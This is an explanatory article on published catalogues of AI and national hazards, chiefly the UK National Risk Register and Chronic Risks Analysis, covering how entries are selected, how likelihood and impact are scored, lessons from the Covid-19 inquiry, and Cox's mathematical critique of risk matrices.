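# Public catalogues of frontier AI hazards: how they are built and how they affect public perception of risk

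## What a public catalogue of AI hazards is

A public catalogue of AI hazards is a published list of ways artificial intelligence might cause harm. Governments, legislators, universities, expert panels and AI companies write such lists. Many concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some lists give each hazard a likelihood and a severity, while others only name and categorise the hazards. A risk register is a list that an organisation maintains, with an owner and usually a score for each entry.

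The British government publishes one national list of risks with scores and one without, and AI has its own entry only in the second, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The four-page entry, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", begins with a definition of AI and mainly assesses frontier systems. According to its summary of evidence, the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months, a figure from a 2023 government review. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, attackers can corrupt the data, and criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material. Automation may eliminate jobs and so reduce tax revenue. The entry also gives examples of current measures, such as the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. For the future, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* predicts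 more disinformation, easier access to AI for unskilled attackers, uncertain effects on employment and perhaps an arms race between countries. A closing diagram links AI to other national risks and includes the possibility that someone may use frontier AI to design bioweapons.

The entry gives no likelihood score, impact score or named owner, and no dates for its "short-term" and "longer-term" futures. Bioweapons and lost tax revenue appear within the same four pages, with no indication of which is the greater concern. The entry omits loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. However, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government includes this risk in a separate AI Risk Register.

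The UK Government deliberately left out scores. It says the usual method, which estimates the probability and impact of a defined event, is poorly suited to long-running and systemic problems. Officials drew on literature reviews, existing government scenarios and workshops about possible futures, then mapped which risks might contribute to others.

### The basic terms

An attack on a water company can illustrate most of the terms a hazard catalogue uses. The UK's 2026 National Risk Register has a new entry on such an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario, in which a malicious actor gets into the systems that run the physical plant and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its own equipment, and recovery could take several months. AI can automate such attacks, which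 makes them faster and allows less skilled people to carry them out, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls a water company's pumps. A threat is a hazard that comes from a hostile actor, such as a criminal gang that means to use the model against the company. If an AI agent shut down the same pumps by mistake during routine maintenance, customers would still lose their water, but there would be no threat in this sense. British officials tend to write of "threats and hazards" as a pair, keeping "hazard" for accidents and natural events. The wider meaning of "hazard" suits AI better because the same model may do harm through someone's malice or through error.

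A risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. "AI could help attackers cut off the water" describes a hazard, and it becomes a statement of risk when someone adds the chance that this will happen and the number of people who would fall ill or go without water. The British system assesses each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after assessors have set aside highly unlikely variations. Assessors score the scenario's likelihood and impact from one to five. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario occurs at least once within two years for malicious acts, or within five years for everything else. Impact is the scale of the harm, judged on seven dimensions that include human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment.

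The attack on the water company is an acute risk, a discrete event that may need an emergency response. The steady spread of cheap and capable attack tools is a chronic risk, a continuing problem that gradually erodes security, the economy or ways of life. Britain scores acute risks in a register and covers chronic risks, including AI, in an unscored analysis. Departments assessing an acute risk must also show how chronic risks make it worse, so the score for a water attack should already include any danger that AI adds. Readers cannot work out AI's contribution from the published score alone.

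### Five kinds of catalogue

Many documents with "risk" in their titles are, by these definitions, lists of hazards. Catalogues also differ in who writes them and for what purpose, and the meaning of a missing score depends on the kind of catalogue.

Civil servants produce national risk registers. In Britain, a department or other public body is responsible for each entry and assesses its likelihood and impact, and experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the assessment. The government intends the register for emergency planners, businesses, voluntary organisations and academics. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. It is the published version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and omits or groups together some highly sensitive matters. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk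 Register* website, a risk is included if it would have "a substantial impact" on safety, security or critical systems at a national level.

Research repositories compile what others have already written about AI hazards. The largest example is *The AI Risk Repository*, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) maintain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them with two taxonomies, one by cause and one by type of harm. They intend it as a common reference for researchers, auditors, policymakers and companies, because writers on AI often use one word for different problems. For example, "privacy" may mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. The repository does not score its entries. It shows how often a topic comes up (the welfare of AI systems in 3% of the frameworks,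 hazards from several AI systems interacting in 7%), but these percentages measure how much attention authors give a topic, not how likely the harm is. To estimate probabilities, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 experts rate the repository's 24 categories of harm in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds.

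Expert synthesis reports assess the evidence in continuous prose. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which is mainly for policymakers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired its first full edition, published in January 2025, and governments nominated its advisory panel. The report groups hazards under broad headings and describes what researchers know about each and where they disagree, but it does not score them on a common numerical scale. Readers therefore get much more of the reasoning than they would from a register, but find it much harder to rank the hazards.

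Incident databases record harms, and sometimes near misses, that have already occurred, so their entries need no estimate of likelihood. In the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, anyone may submit a news report and editors decide whether to accept it. Engineers, researchers and journalists use it to look up how systems have failed. However, an incident database will hold many cases of fraud with faked voices and none of a catastrophe that has yet to occur, and the number of cases depends heavily on what journalists choose to report.

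Laws and company policies contain lists of dangerous capabilities that a model might have, such as the ability to give expert help to somebody building a biological weapon. Legislators, regulators and the developers' own safety teams write these lists, chiefly for the people who must comply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, singles out four subjects: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such lists generally set thresholds. If tests show that a model has passed one, the developer must provide certain safeguards, whether or not anybody has estimated the chance of disaster.

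### From confidential assessments to AI lists

Registers of national risks are much older than public worry about frontier AI. Britain's Cabinet Office has updated a confidential National Risk Assessment since 2005, according to *The National Risk Register's Value to Business and Communities*, a 2013 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. By 2013 the assessment covered some 80 to 90 types of emergency. The plan to publish a register came out of the National Security Strategy of March 2008. In a speech quoted in the blog post *Risks Revealed* (2008), Gordon Brown, then prime minister, promised a register that would let the public "see at first hand the challenges we face". The first edition came out on 8 August 2008.

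According to RUSI, writing the register posed two problems. The public tended to mistrust government publications of this sort, and the text had to be detailed enough to be useful without covering every conceivable emergency. The result was a clear, dispassionate document meant to inform organisations without compelling them to act. In 2009 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, praised the register as innovative practice in communicating risk and called it the start of a dialogue with the public. Later editions disclosed more. The register included chronic risks until 2020, when the government began to treat them separately. The list of chronic risks published in January 2025 gave AI only a line in a table, because the full analysis was still classified. The four-page entry came out six months later.

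Lists of AI hazards became common only in the 2020s. Of the 74 frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected, all but five date from after 2020. In its *Foreword* to the 2023 register, the UK Government named AI among the technologies that bring new risks. That year the Government Office for Science also published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI, and in November the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The MIT repository held just over 700 risks from 43 frameworks when it opened in 2024, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. By March 2026 the number of risks had more than doubled.

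The MIT group added 31 documents on the recommendation of experts, and each document brought its own headings and sub-headings, many of which overlap with earlier ones. The figure of 1,725 therefore counts categories in publications rather than separate dangers, and its increase over two years does not mean that AI became twice as dangerous.

### Planning and informing

The Cabinet Office's news release *National Risk Register* (2008) presented the first edition of the public register as a way to make people more aware of the risks and to encourage individuals and organisations to think about their own preparedness. The UK Government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition*, written for the 2012 update, still gave public awareness as the register's core function. By 2025 the emphasis had changed. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) states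 that it "is not targeted at the general public" and directs households to a separate website called Prepare. The web page for the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) gives practitioners as the audience. Yet the guide that came with the 2026 edition places the register within a "national conversation" about risk, and Defence Online (2026) reported plans for a public preparedness campaign.

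The government has understandably gone back and forth, because planners want the worst plausible case, while the public mostly wants to know what will probably happen and what to do about it. A hospital that can cope with the worst case can cope with milder ones. The 2026 guide has an entry for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen in which up to half the population falls ill, with a likelihood of 5 to 25%. A planner would treat that as an upper limit to prepare for, but a hurried reader can easily mistake it for a forecast. Something similar happened with the first edition, when planners were working from a worst case based on influenza. In a passage quoted in *Risks Revealed*, The Scotsman told readers that a flu pandemic would kill between 50,000 and 750,000 people, with half the population "likely" to become infected. The Times called the register an official table of "reasons to be fearful".

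Neither purpose has clearly been achieved. The Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, reports in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that just over 40% of organisations use country or industry risk registers when they scan for future dangers. Only 3.4% of the practitioners it surveyed named pandemics or other non-occupational disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although a pandemic is among the highest-scoring entries in the register. RUSI quotes an international peer review of British disaster policy that found plenty of information available to the public but no clear sign that people acted on it. That review is more than a decade old and dealt more with floods and epidemics than with software.

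The conflict is sharper for AI. The 2025 register offers households five simple steps, including testing smoke alarms, writing down emergency telephone numbers and signing up for flood warnings. These are sensible, and some would help in a power cut, whatever its cause, but none makes harm from AI less likely. The measures in the AI entry are all for governments, laboratories and public services to take. A private citizen who reads the entry learns that the problem is serious and will last, but finds very little to do about it.

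People who defend publication expect it to benefit readers. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the 2025 register, argued that openness lets people scrutinise the government's assessments and press it to act differently, and the 2026 guide adds that the risks are "not inevitable". Critics expect that a permanent list, renewed every year or two, will make insecurity seem normal, so that people come to accept a danger as lasting and stop asking who might remove it. Only evidence about how these catalogues affect readers can settle the dispute.

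## How a national risk register chooses its hazards

British government departments keep their own registers of what could go wrong in their fields, and the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is a selection from these. Officials therefore make most of the choices long before the public sees a list. An internal Cabinet Office guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, sets out the rules in detail. The guide dates from before 2022, and the government has since changed parts of the method.

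### How a hazard gets on to the list

A department that wants to add a risk writes a justification and cites its sources. The justification may be based on lessons from an emergency or an exercise, new research, or a change in circumstances, such as an attacker acquiring better tools. For example, the UK Government added an attack on a water company to the 2026 register in response to reported cyber attacks on the water sector.

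A cross-government steering group then discusses the proposal. According to the guide, members consider whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry covers, whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and how adding it would affect emergency planning.

The guide has four tests for including a risk, though the published registers mention only a threshold of substantial national impact. The risk must count as a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or seriously threaten national security. It must be credible within the next two years. For an accident or natural event, this generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, it means evidence that somebody intends and is able to carry it out and that Britain is vulnerable. The risk must be able to cause considerable harm and be difficult to respond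 to. Finally, it should represent a whole type of risk, because the government tries to avoid listing several scenarios with very similar consequences.

Because of the last test, the assessment contains a sample of dangers rather than a full list. Planners mostly prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so they need only one good example of each. A hazard's absence from the register therefore does not show that the government thinks it unlikely. Officials may have decided that another entry already covers its effects.

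Proposed risks that are left out of the register go on a separate list of "risks under review". A risk may be left out because it is too small to challenge central government, too improbable, or too similar to a more likely risk. Its description may also be too specific to assess, or there may be too little evidence. Lack of evidence is a particular obstacle for new technologies, because a kind of failure that has never happened has no historical record like the one for floods. Such a failure can stay off the register even if nobody has judged it harmless.

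The owner of an accepted risk is usually the department that deals with the subject every day. The health department owned the entry on pandemic influenza, for example, and the energy department leads on a national power cut. The owner has to assess the risk and ensure that there are plans to prevent it, respond to it and recover from it.

### Writing and challenging the worst case

The owner next writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, which should be based on material such as intelligence reports, data or past events, according to the guide. Every owner has to describe a worst case so that the assessment does not compare the mildest version of one risk with the most severe version of another.

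Outside experts and specialists within government then look for errors, gaps and inconsistent scores. When the Cabinet Office wrote the guide, ten independent groups, on subjects including cyber security, essential services and human behaviour, reviewed only the risks that affected the most parts of government. The system has since become more formal. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, now review the risks, according to the yearly report on the Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2026).

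Disease shows how much depends on the choice of scenario. The 2014 assessment, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also released, had an entry for an influenza pandemic that might affect up to half the population in waves of 12 to 15 weeks. Another entry covered emerging infectious diseases. Officials based it on the outbreak in 2002 and 2003 of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which a coronavirus caused. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, compares the deaths in the two scenarios across three editions:

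| Edition | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the emerging disease scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The two scenarios also differed in what officials assumed about the response. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, reasoning that the effect would depend on the virus. In the 2019 emerging disease scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The two entries were therefore not directly comparable, although the rule on worst cases was supposed to make them so.

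The risk assessment had no scenario for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, so planners had given too little thought to the equipment and skills that such a disease would require, including those for testing and contact tracing. The inquiry called the omission a fundamental error by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that then ran the assessment. It rejected the argument that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. According to successive risk assessments, the health department also had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received one that covered the whole country, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

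Katharine Hammond, who directed the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the method to the inquiry, saying that no government can plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. In her view, a good assessment identifies the capabilities a country needs, and the government then adapts them to events. The Cabinet Office likewise explains that planners expected an influenza plan to overlap considerably with a plan for any other airborne disease. This argument is reasonable for hospital beds and staff absence, which matter in any large epidemic, but much weaker for contact tracing, which officials had considered only for a small outbreak.

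The inquiry also criticised planners for concentrating on the consequences of a pandemic and neglecting ways to prevent one. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, said that the register was based on the assumption that large numbers of people would fall ill. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that the government had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised a similar complaint in 2013, when he told the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but much less consistently for preventing them.

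### What the government changed

The government had heard some of this criticism before the inquiry began. In January 2021 it commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the NSRA. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the academy recommended in September 2021 that each risk have a range of scenarios. It also advised officials to look first at the impact of an event and at the country's ability to prevent it, respond and recover, rather than set priorities mainly by likelihood, which is hard to estimate with confidence for every risk.

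The 2022 assessment replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario, and a year later the Cabinet Office added an analysis of how risks can trigger or worsen one another. In its reply to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on a single scenario. It said that its guidance already required departments to consider several, and that the assessment listed variations of a scenario separately if they needed very different plans. However, it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities. It also promised to state the assumptions behind each scenario more clearly.

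The government has taken longer to act on the academy's advice on likelihood. In its reply of January 2025, it promised to pilot a method based on preparedness by 2026. Six months later, the UK Government (2025) reported that work on the pilot had begun with the academy. A wider review of the NSRA's method now covers the use of multiple scenarios, and its lessons will take effect from 2027, six years after the academy made its recommendations.

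Health officials have moved faster within their own field. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) applies a version of the national method to diseases and environmental hazards. Its scenarios fall under seven themes and include a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. This scenario fills the gap that the inquiry found, but only after Covid-19 had provided evidence of the risk.

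### Acute risks, chronic risks and rolling updates

A worst-case scenario is easiest to write for an event with a beginning and an end, such as a gas pipeline explosion. Before 2022 the NSRA also covered chronic problems such as modern slavery. Officials had designed its method for emergencies, so risk owners had to turn each chronic problem into an artificial event by describing it as an increase over a set period.

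The 2022 assessment left out chronic risks, so they also disappeared from the next public register, in 2023. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that chronic risks usually call for changes in policy or strategy rather than an emergency response. The government also wanted a register that emergency planners would find easier to use. The separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks under seven themes.

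The split makes sense for a fire brigade or a hospital, but it can mislead anyone who treats the register as a ranking of national dangers. The same 2023 document estimates that drug-resistant infections kill 7,600 people in Britain each year. An acute event that killed more than 1,000 people would receive the highest score for deaths, yet drug resistance is not on the risk matrix. The boundary is also hard to draw for hazards that can do both sudden and gradual harm. The government acknowledged in 2023 that AI is one of them.

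The government used to revise its whole assessment of acute risks at intervals. Departments can now update an entry whenever the evidence or the situation changes, and the NSRA changes several times a year. The 2025 register was the first to draw on this system. It lists changes to 11 entries since 2023, most of them to the scenario or its variations. Only three entries received a different score. For example, a disruption to global oil trade routes is now rated more likely, and an outbreak of African swine fever is rated more serious.

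Rolling updates let officials replace old assumptions before the next full review, but outsiders benefit less. The July 2026 public edition appeared a year and a half after the previous one. A business that relies on the register may therefore be using an assessment that the government has already replaced, with no way of knowing which entries are out of date.

### What publication removes

The UK Government withholds or groups sensitive entries mainly to protect national security and commercial secrets. Its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) put terrorist attacks into broad groups, such as attacks on crowded places, to keep their exact positions secret. The 2023 edition disclosed much more, and the government described it as the first based directly on the classified assessment, but it still grouped sensitive risks.

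A group's position on the matrix is the average of its members' scores. If one attack scores five for impact and two others score two, the group appears at three, and readers cannot tell that it contains a catastrophe. Averaging also makes changes over time hard to interpret. When the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from four to three in 2025, one kind of attack may have become far less likely, or several may have become slightly less so. The Cabinet Office also describes a conventional attack on the British mainland in the 2025 edition without plotting it, and it removed the matrix for a malicious drone incident.

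The House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning had secrecy as one of its main concerns. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), it argued that the government should publish much more of its assessment and look further ahead. It also proposed a new office for preparedness under a government chief risk officer. Ministers accepted the general case for openness. The 2020 register had covered only the following two years, and the 2023 edition extended this to five years for accidents and natural hazards. The government did not create the proposed office but has appointed a Head of Resilience within the Cabinet Office.

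Other countries divide the work differently. In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes and other expert bodies prepares the national risk analysis for the government. The analysis covers about the next five years, and its findings are published in detail. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection covered 44 hazards in its 2020 analysis and published a dossier on each, with a scenario. It expresses the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters as once in so many years, so its results do not depend on a window of two or five years. The Dutch system gives researchers more of the influence over the choice of hazards that departments have in Britain. This should make it easier to include a danger that no ministry wants to take responsibility for, although researchers have less power than a ministry to act on what they find.

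The UK's devolved governments could have chosen hazards to suit their own populations, but before the pandemic they mostly copied the national method. Scotland published its only separate assessment in 2018. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones and did not adequately examine what made Scotland different. Northern Ireland did not update its 2013 assessment before the pandemic, and Wales had no national risk register. Wales has since developed one with its local emergency planners, but it is classified.

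### A list is not a system for managing risk

Even a well-chosen list may have little effect on what a government does. Suzanne Raine, a trustee of the defence institute RUSI, argues this in *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, her RUSI commentary on the December 2020 edition. A pandemic had long been at the top of the register, yet Britain was badly prepared when one came. Raine thinks officials wrongly assumed that they had begun to manage threats once they had ranked them by likelihood. A government is taken by surprise when its analysts misread the information or its leaders fail to act on a correct reading, and arranging threats in a matrix doesn't prevent either mistake.

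Raine mainly criticises the system of departmental owners, in which each department watches its own risks and decides when to raise the alarm. Departments differ in their analytical skill and in how readily they become alarmed. Some also have more influence at the centre of government, so their risks may receive more attention. She proposed a central unit whose analysts would follow all the risks continuously and formally warn when one was growing. She also objects that the register lists bad things that could happen to the country but omits the "missing half" of her title, which is whatever might prevent the government from achieving its own aims. For example, a trade policy might fail because international rules change.

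The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later reached a similar conclusion about ownership. It recommended that the government abolish lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole of society and put the Cabinet Office in charge. The government declined, on the grounds that departments know their sectors best and a second set of planners at the centre could cause confusion. The Cabinet Office and the responsible department now jointly lead on each of these risks. Rolling updates meet part of Raine's demand for continuous assessment, but a department can still revise an entry without anyone acting on it.

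The UK Government tests its preparedness more directly outside the register. In 2026 it reviewed 23 emergency capabilities against its worst-case planning assumptions and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. It says it is now addressing the weaknesses the exercise found. The assessment is internal, so the public can read how likely and how harmful the government thinks a disaster would be, but not how well it expects to cope.

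## How likelihood and impact become a score

In the National Risk Register (NRR), an entry's likelihood and impact scores determine its position on the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The government does not multiply the scores or publish a combined total.

### The scales

The Cabinet Office set out these bands in the 2025 edition. Deaths, casualties and cost are only some of the measures of impact.

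| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

The overlap between the first two casualty bands is probably a misprint, since a boundary at 16 would fit the pattern of the others.

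A risk with a chance of just over one in four gets the highest likelihood score. The government explains that this is because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The register also matches the bands to the standard phrases British intelligence analysts use. "Remote chance" covers the lowest three bands, and the top band includes everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain".

The scales are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the likelihood or impact. A likelihood score of three means a chance about five times as high as a score of two. If the likelihood scale instead had five equal steps from 0 to 100%, every event with a chance below 20% would score one, and the matrix would hardly separate the entries.

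Bands for deaths also grow fivefold, but bands for cost grow tenfold, so each death is equivalent to a larger financial loss in large disasters than in small ones. At the top of the first band, eight deaths have the same score as a loss of almost £10 million, or roughly £1.2 million per death. At the top of the fourth, 1,000 deaths have the same score as a loss of almost £10 billion, or about £10 million per death. The register does not state whether officials intended this difference.

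Assessors score seven dimensions of impact from zero to five, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services, such as transport, health care, water and energy
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the courts
- international relations, including breaches of international law

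The behavioural dimension makes public reaction part of the score. In the older internal guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, this dimension had two indicators, public perception and public outrage. A hazard that people find especially alarming can therefore score higher than an equally deadly one that they accept.

A department enters its estimates in a spreadsheet. Under the older guide, the Cabinet Office then converted them into scores with an "impact assessment tool". The 2025 register says only that officials combine the seven scores into one. The UK Government's 2026 guide adds that the overall impact is "driven by the most severe consequences", but gives no formula. The formula could matter a great deal. For example, a software failure that cost tens of billions of pounds but did little other damage might score five for the economy and one for everything else. A simple average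 would be below two, while a rule that took the highest score would give five.

The 2026 guide keeps the five likelihood bands, the seven dimensions and the names of the impact levels, which run from "minor" to "catastrophic". It does not list the bands for deaths and cost, but these have probably stayed the same. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new "moderate" entries involve up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs, which matches a score of three in 2025.

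Some entries have moved a long way on these scales. Loss of drinking water moved from the lowest impact row in the 2025 matrix to the highest in the 2026 matrix. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. The low score had stood since at least 2023, so for about three years planners had a score that the government now considers far too low.

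### Two ways to estimate likelihood

For accidents and natural hazards, departments base the five-year likelihood on data, modelling and expert analysis. This works best for hazards with a long history, such as floods.

Past frequency is a poorer guide to attacks, because attackers choose their moment and learn from failure. Officials instead consider intent, capability and vulnerability. For an attack on a water company, they would ask whether anybody wants to disrupt the supply, whether they have the skill and tools to do it, and how well the company protects its systems. Officials combine the three judgements into one percentage, this time for a two-year period. The published method does not give the weight of each judgement.

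AI affects this estimate mainly through capability, since automated tools let less skilled people attempt an attack. It may also increase vulnerability if companies connect new software to old equipment. Accidents that an AI system causes without anyone intending harm belong under the first method, but there is little historical data to model them with, so estimates depend heavily on expert opinion.

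The UK Government assesses the likelihood of attacks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. It plots both kinds of risk on the same axis, but an event has more time to happen in five years than in two, so the result is not the "like-for-like comparison" the government says it is.

An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores three. The chance of avoiding it for two years is 96%. Five years is two and a half times as long, so at a constant rate the chance of avoiding it for five years is 0.96 to the power of 2.5, or about 90%. The chance of at least one attack in five years is then about 10%, which would score four. The score would also rise from three to four for any other attack with a two-year chance between about 2% and 5%, which is most of the band for a score of three. Anyone who compares an attack with an accident in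 the same column will therefore tend to underestimate the attack.

The assumption of a constant rate may be wrong, because police may arrest the gang or the company may repair its defences. That is a good reason not to forecast attacks five years ahead, but officials could avoid the mismatch by also publishing a two-year figure for accidents. The mismatch began with the 2023 edition, as the 2020 register used two years for everything.

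### Differences that the bands hide

Bands can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. A 1% chance of 201 deaths and a 5% chance of 200 deaths both fall in the 1–5% likelihood band, but the first scores four for impact and the second scores three. The matrix therefore shows the first as the worse risk, even though its expected number of deaths is lower. This number is likelihood multiplied by deaths, or the average if the same situation arose many times, and it is about 2 for the first hazard and 10 for the second.

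The top impact band causes a more serious problem because it begins just above 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. The 2019 influenza scenario, with 820,000 deaths, received the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,001 people would. If the scale continued upward in fivefold bands, that pandemic would score nine, and the death of everyone in Britain would score eleven. *Safety Risk Matrices*, the Ministry of Defence's guidance for military equipment, requires each axis to cover the full range of outcomes considered possible. An open-ended band technically meets this requirement, but it gives the largest disasters the same score.

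This can reverse the order of two risks by a wide margin. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, and a 20% chance of 1,100 deaths is 220. Both score five for impact, but the first scores one for likelihood and the second scores four, so the matrix puts the smaller risk three columns ahead. Lists of AI hazards include possible catastrophes like the first, with a low or disputed probability and an enormous death toll. Deaths beyond the first thousand or so would not raise such a hazard's score on this matrix.

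Harm outside Britain also has little effect on the score, because assessors concentrate on domestic impacts even when the event happens abroad. This focus is reasonable for a national emergency plan, but a disaster caused by a widely used AI model could do most of its damage in other countries.

The lowest likelihood band may also be proportionally wider than the three middle bands, which each cover a fivefold range. The older guide's usual threshold for accidents was a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or about 0.005% over five years. If that threshold still applies, the lowest band runs from 0.005% to 0.2%, a fortyfold range.

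Even exact figures for the worst case would not give a hazard's total expected harm, because milder versions can also kill. Suppose the worst form of an epidemic has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, and a milder form has a 30% chance of killing 100. The worst case contributes 10 expected deaths and the milder one 30, so a register that scores only the worst case omits most of the expected deaths. Officials do add further scenarios for a risk if their impacts would differ substantially or they would need significantly different plans.

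### Cox's objections to risk matrices

Many other organisations sort hazards with risk matrices, which are grids that assign a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that some rating errors are unavoidable with these grids. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many hazards of very different sizes share a rating, and some smaller risks get higher ratings than larger ones.

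Cox measured risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, and asked what a coloured matrix must do to agree with that measure. In the usual scheme, red cells have the highest priority, green cells the lowest and yellow cells something in between. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains his three conditions:

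- *Weak consistency:* every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness:* a hazard that grows gradually in both likelihood and impact cannot pass straight from green to red.
- *Consistent colouring:* risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox applied it only to red and green.

The last condition cannot be fully met because of the shape of the cells. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1. A likelihood of 0.8 with an impact of 0.2 gives a risk of 0.16, and so do 0.4 with 0.4 and 0.2 with 0.8. Points of equal risk form a downward-sloping curve across the grid. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve always cuts through cells, with larger risks on one side and smaller ones on the other.

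Two cells that share an edge must therefore contain some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, since that would break weak consistency. A red cell also cannot lie in the left column or the bottom row, where the likelihood or the impact may be close to zero. Cox derived from the three conditions the only acceptable three-colour pattern for a three-by-three grid. The left column and bottom row must be green, the top right cell red and the rest yellow. A four-by-four grid has the same pattern, with four red cells in the top right corner.

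People who design matrices often ignore these rules. An article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT reports that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured grids, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. There is no scientific method for choosing the width of the bands, so many practitioners use their company's bands.

Cox's colouring has its own problem with extreme hazards, because it makes the whole left column green however severe the impact. This is sensible if impact has a maximum, since a tiny chance of a limited harm is a small risk. But the British scale has no maximum, so its cell for the lowest likelihood and highest impact can contain both negligible and gigantic risks. Under weak consistency, such a cell can be neither red nor green. A low-probability AI catastrophe would belong in this cell, and readers would learn very little about it from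 the colour.

Many organisations multiply the two scores, which makes the problem worse. The scores from one to five are ordinal, so they give an order but don't measure size. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes up Cox's criticism and objects that people have come to use such matrices without question. On the British scales, a 50% chance of 3 deaths scores five for likelihood and one for impact, while a 2% chance of 90 deaths scores three for both. The expected deaths are similar, at 1.5 and 1.8, but the products of the scores are 5 and 9.

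#### When a matrix is worse than a coin

One of Cox's results concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains it with a two-by-two grid. A hazard that is high on both scales is rated high, one that is low on both is rated low, and the rest are rated medium. In this example, likelihood and severity always add up to a fixed number.

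Suppose that each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and that the boundary between low and high is 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium because its likelihood is high, but its risk (likelihood times severity) is only 0.09. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard is in fact a smaller risk than every low one, so tossing a coin would be a better way to pick the worse of the two than using the matrix, which would always be wrong.

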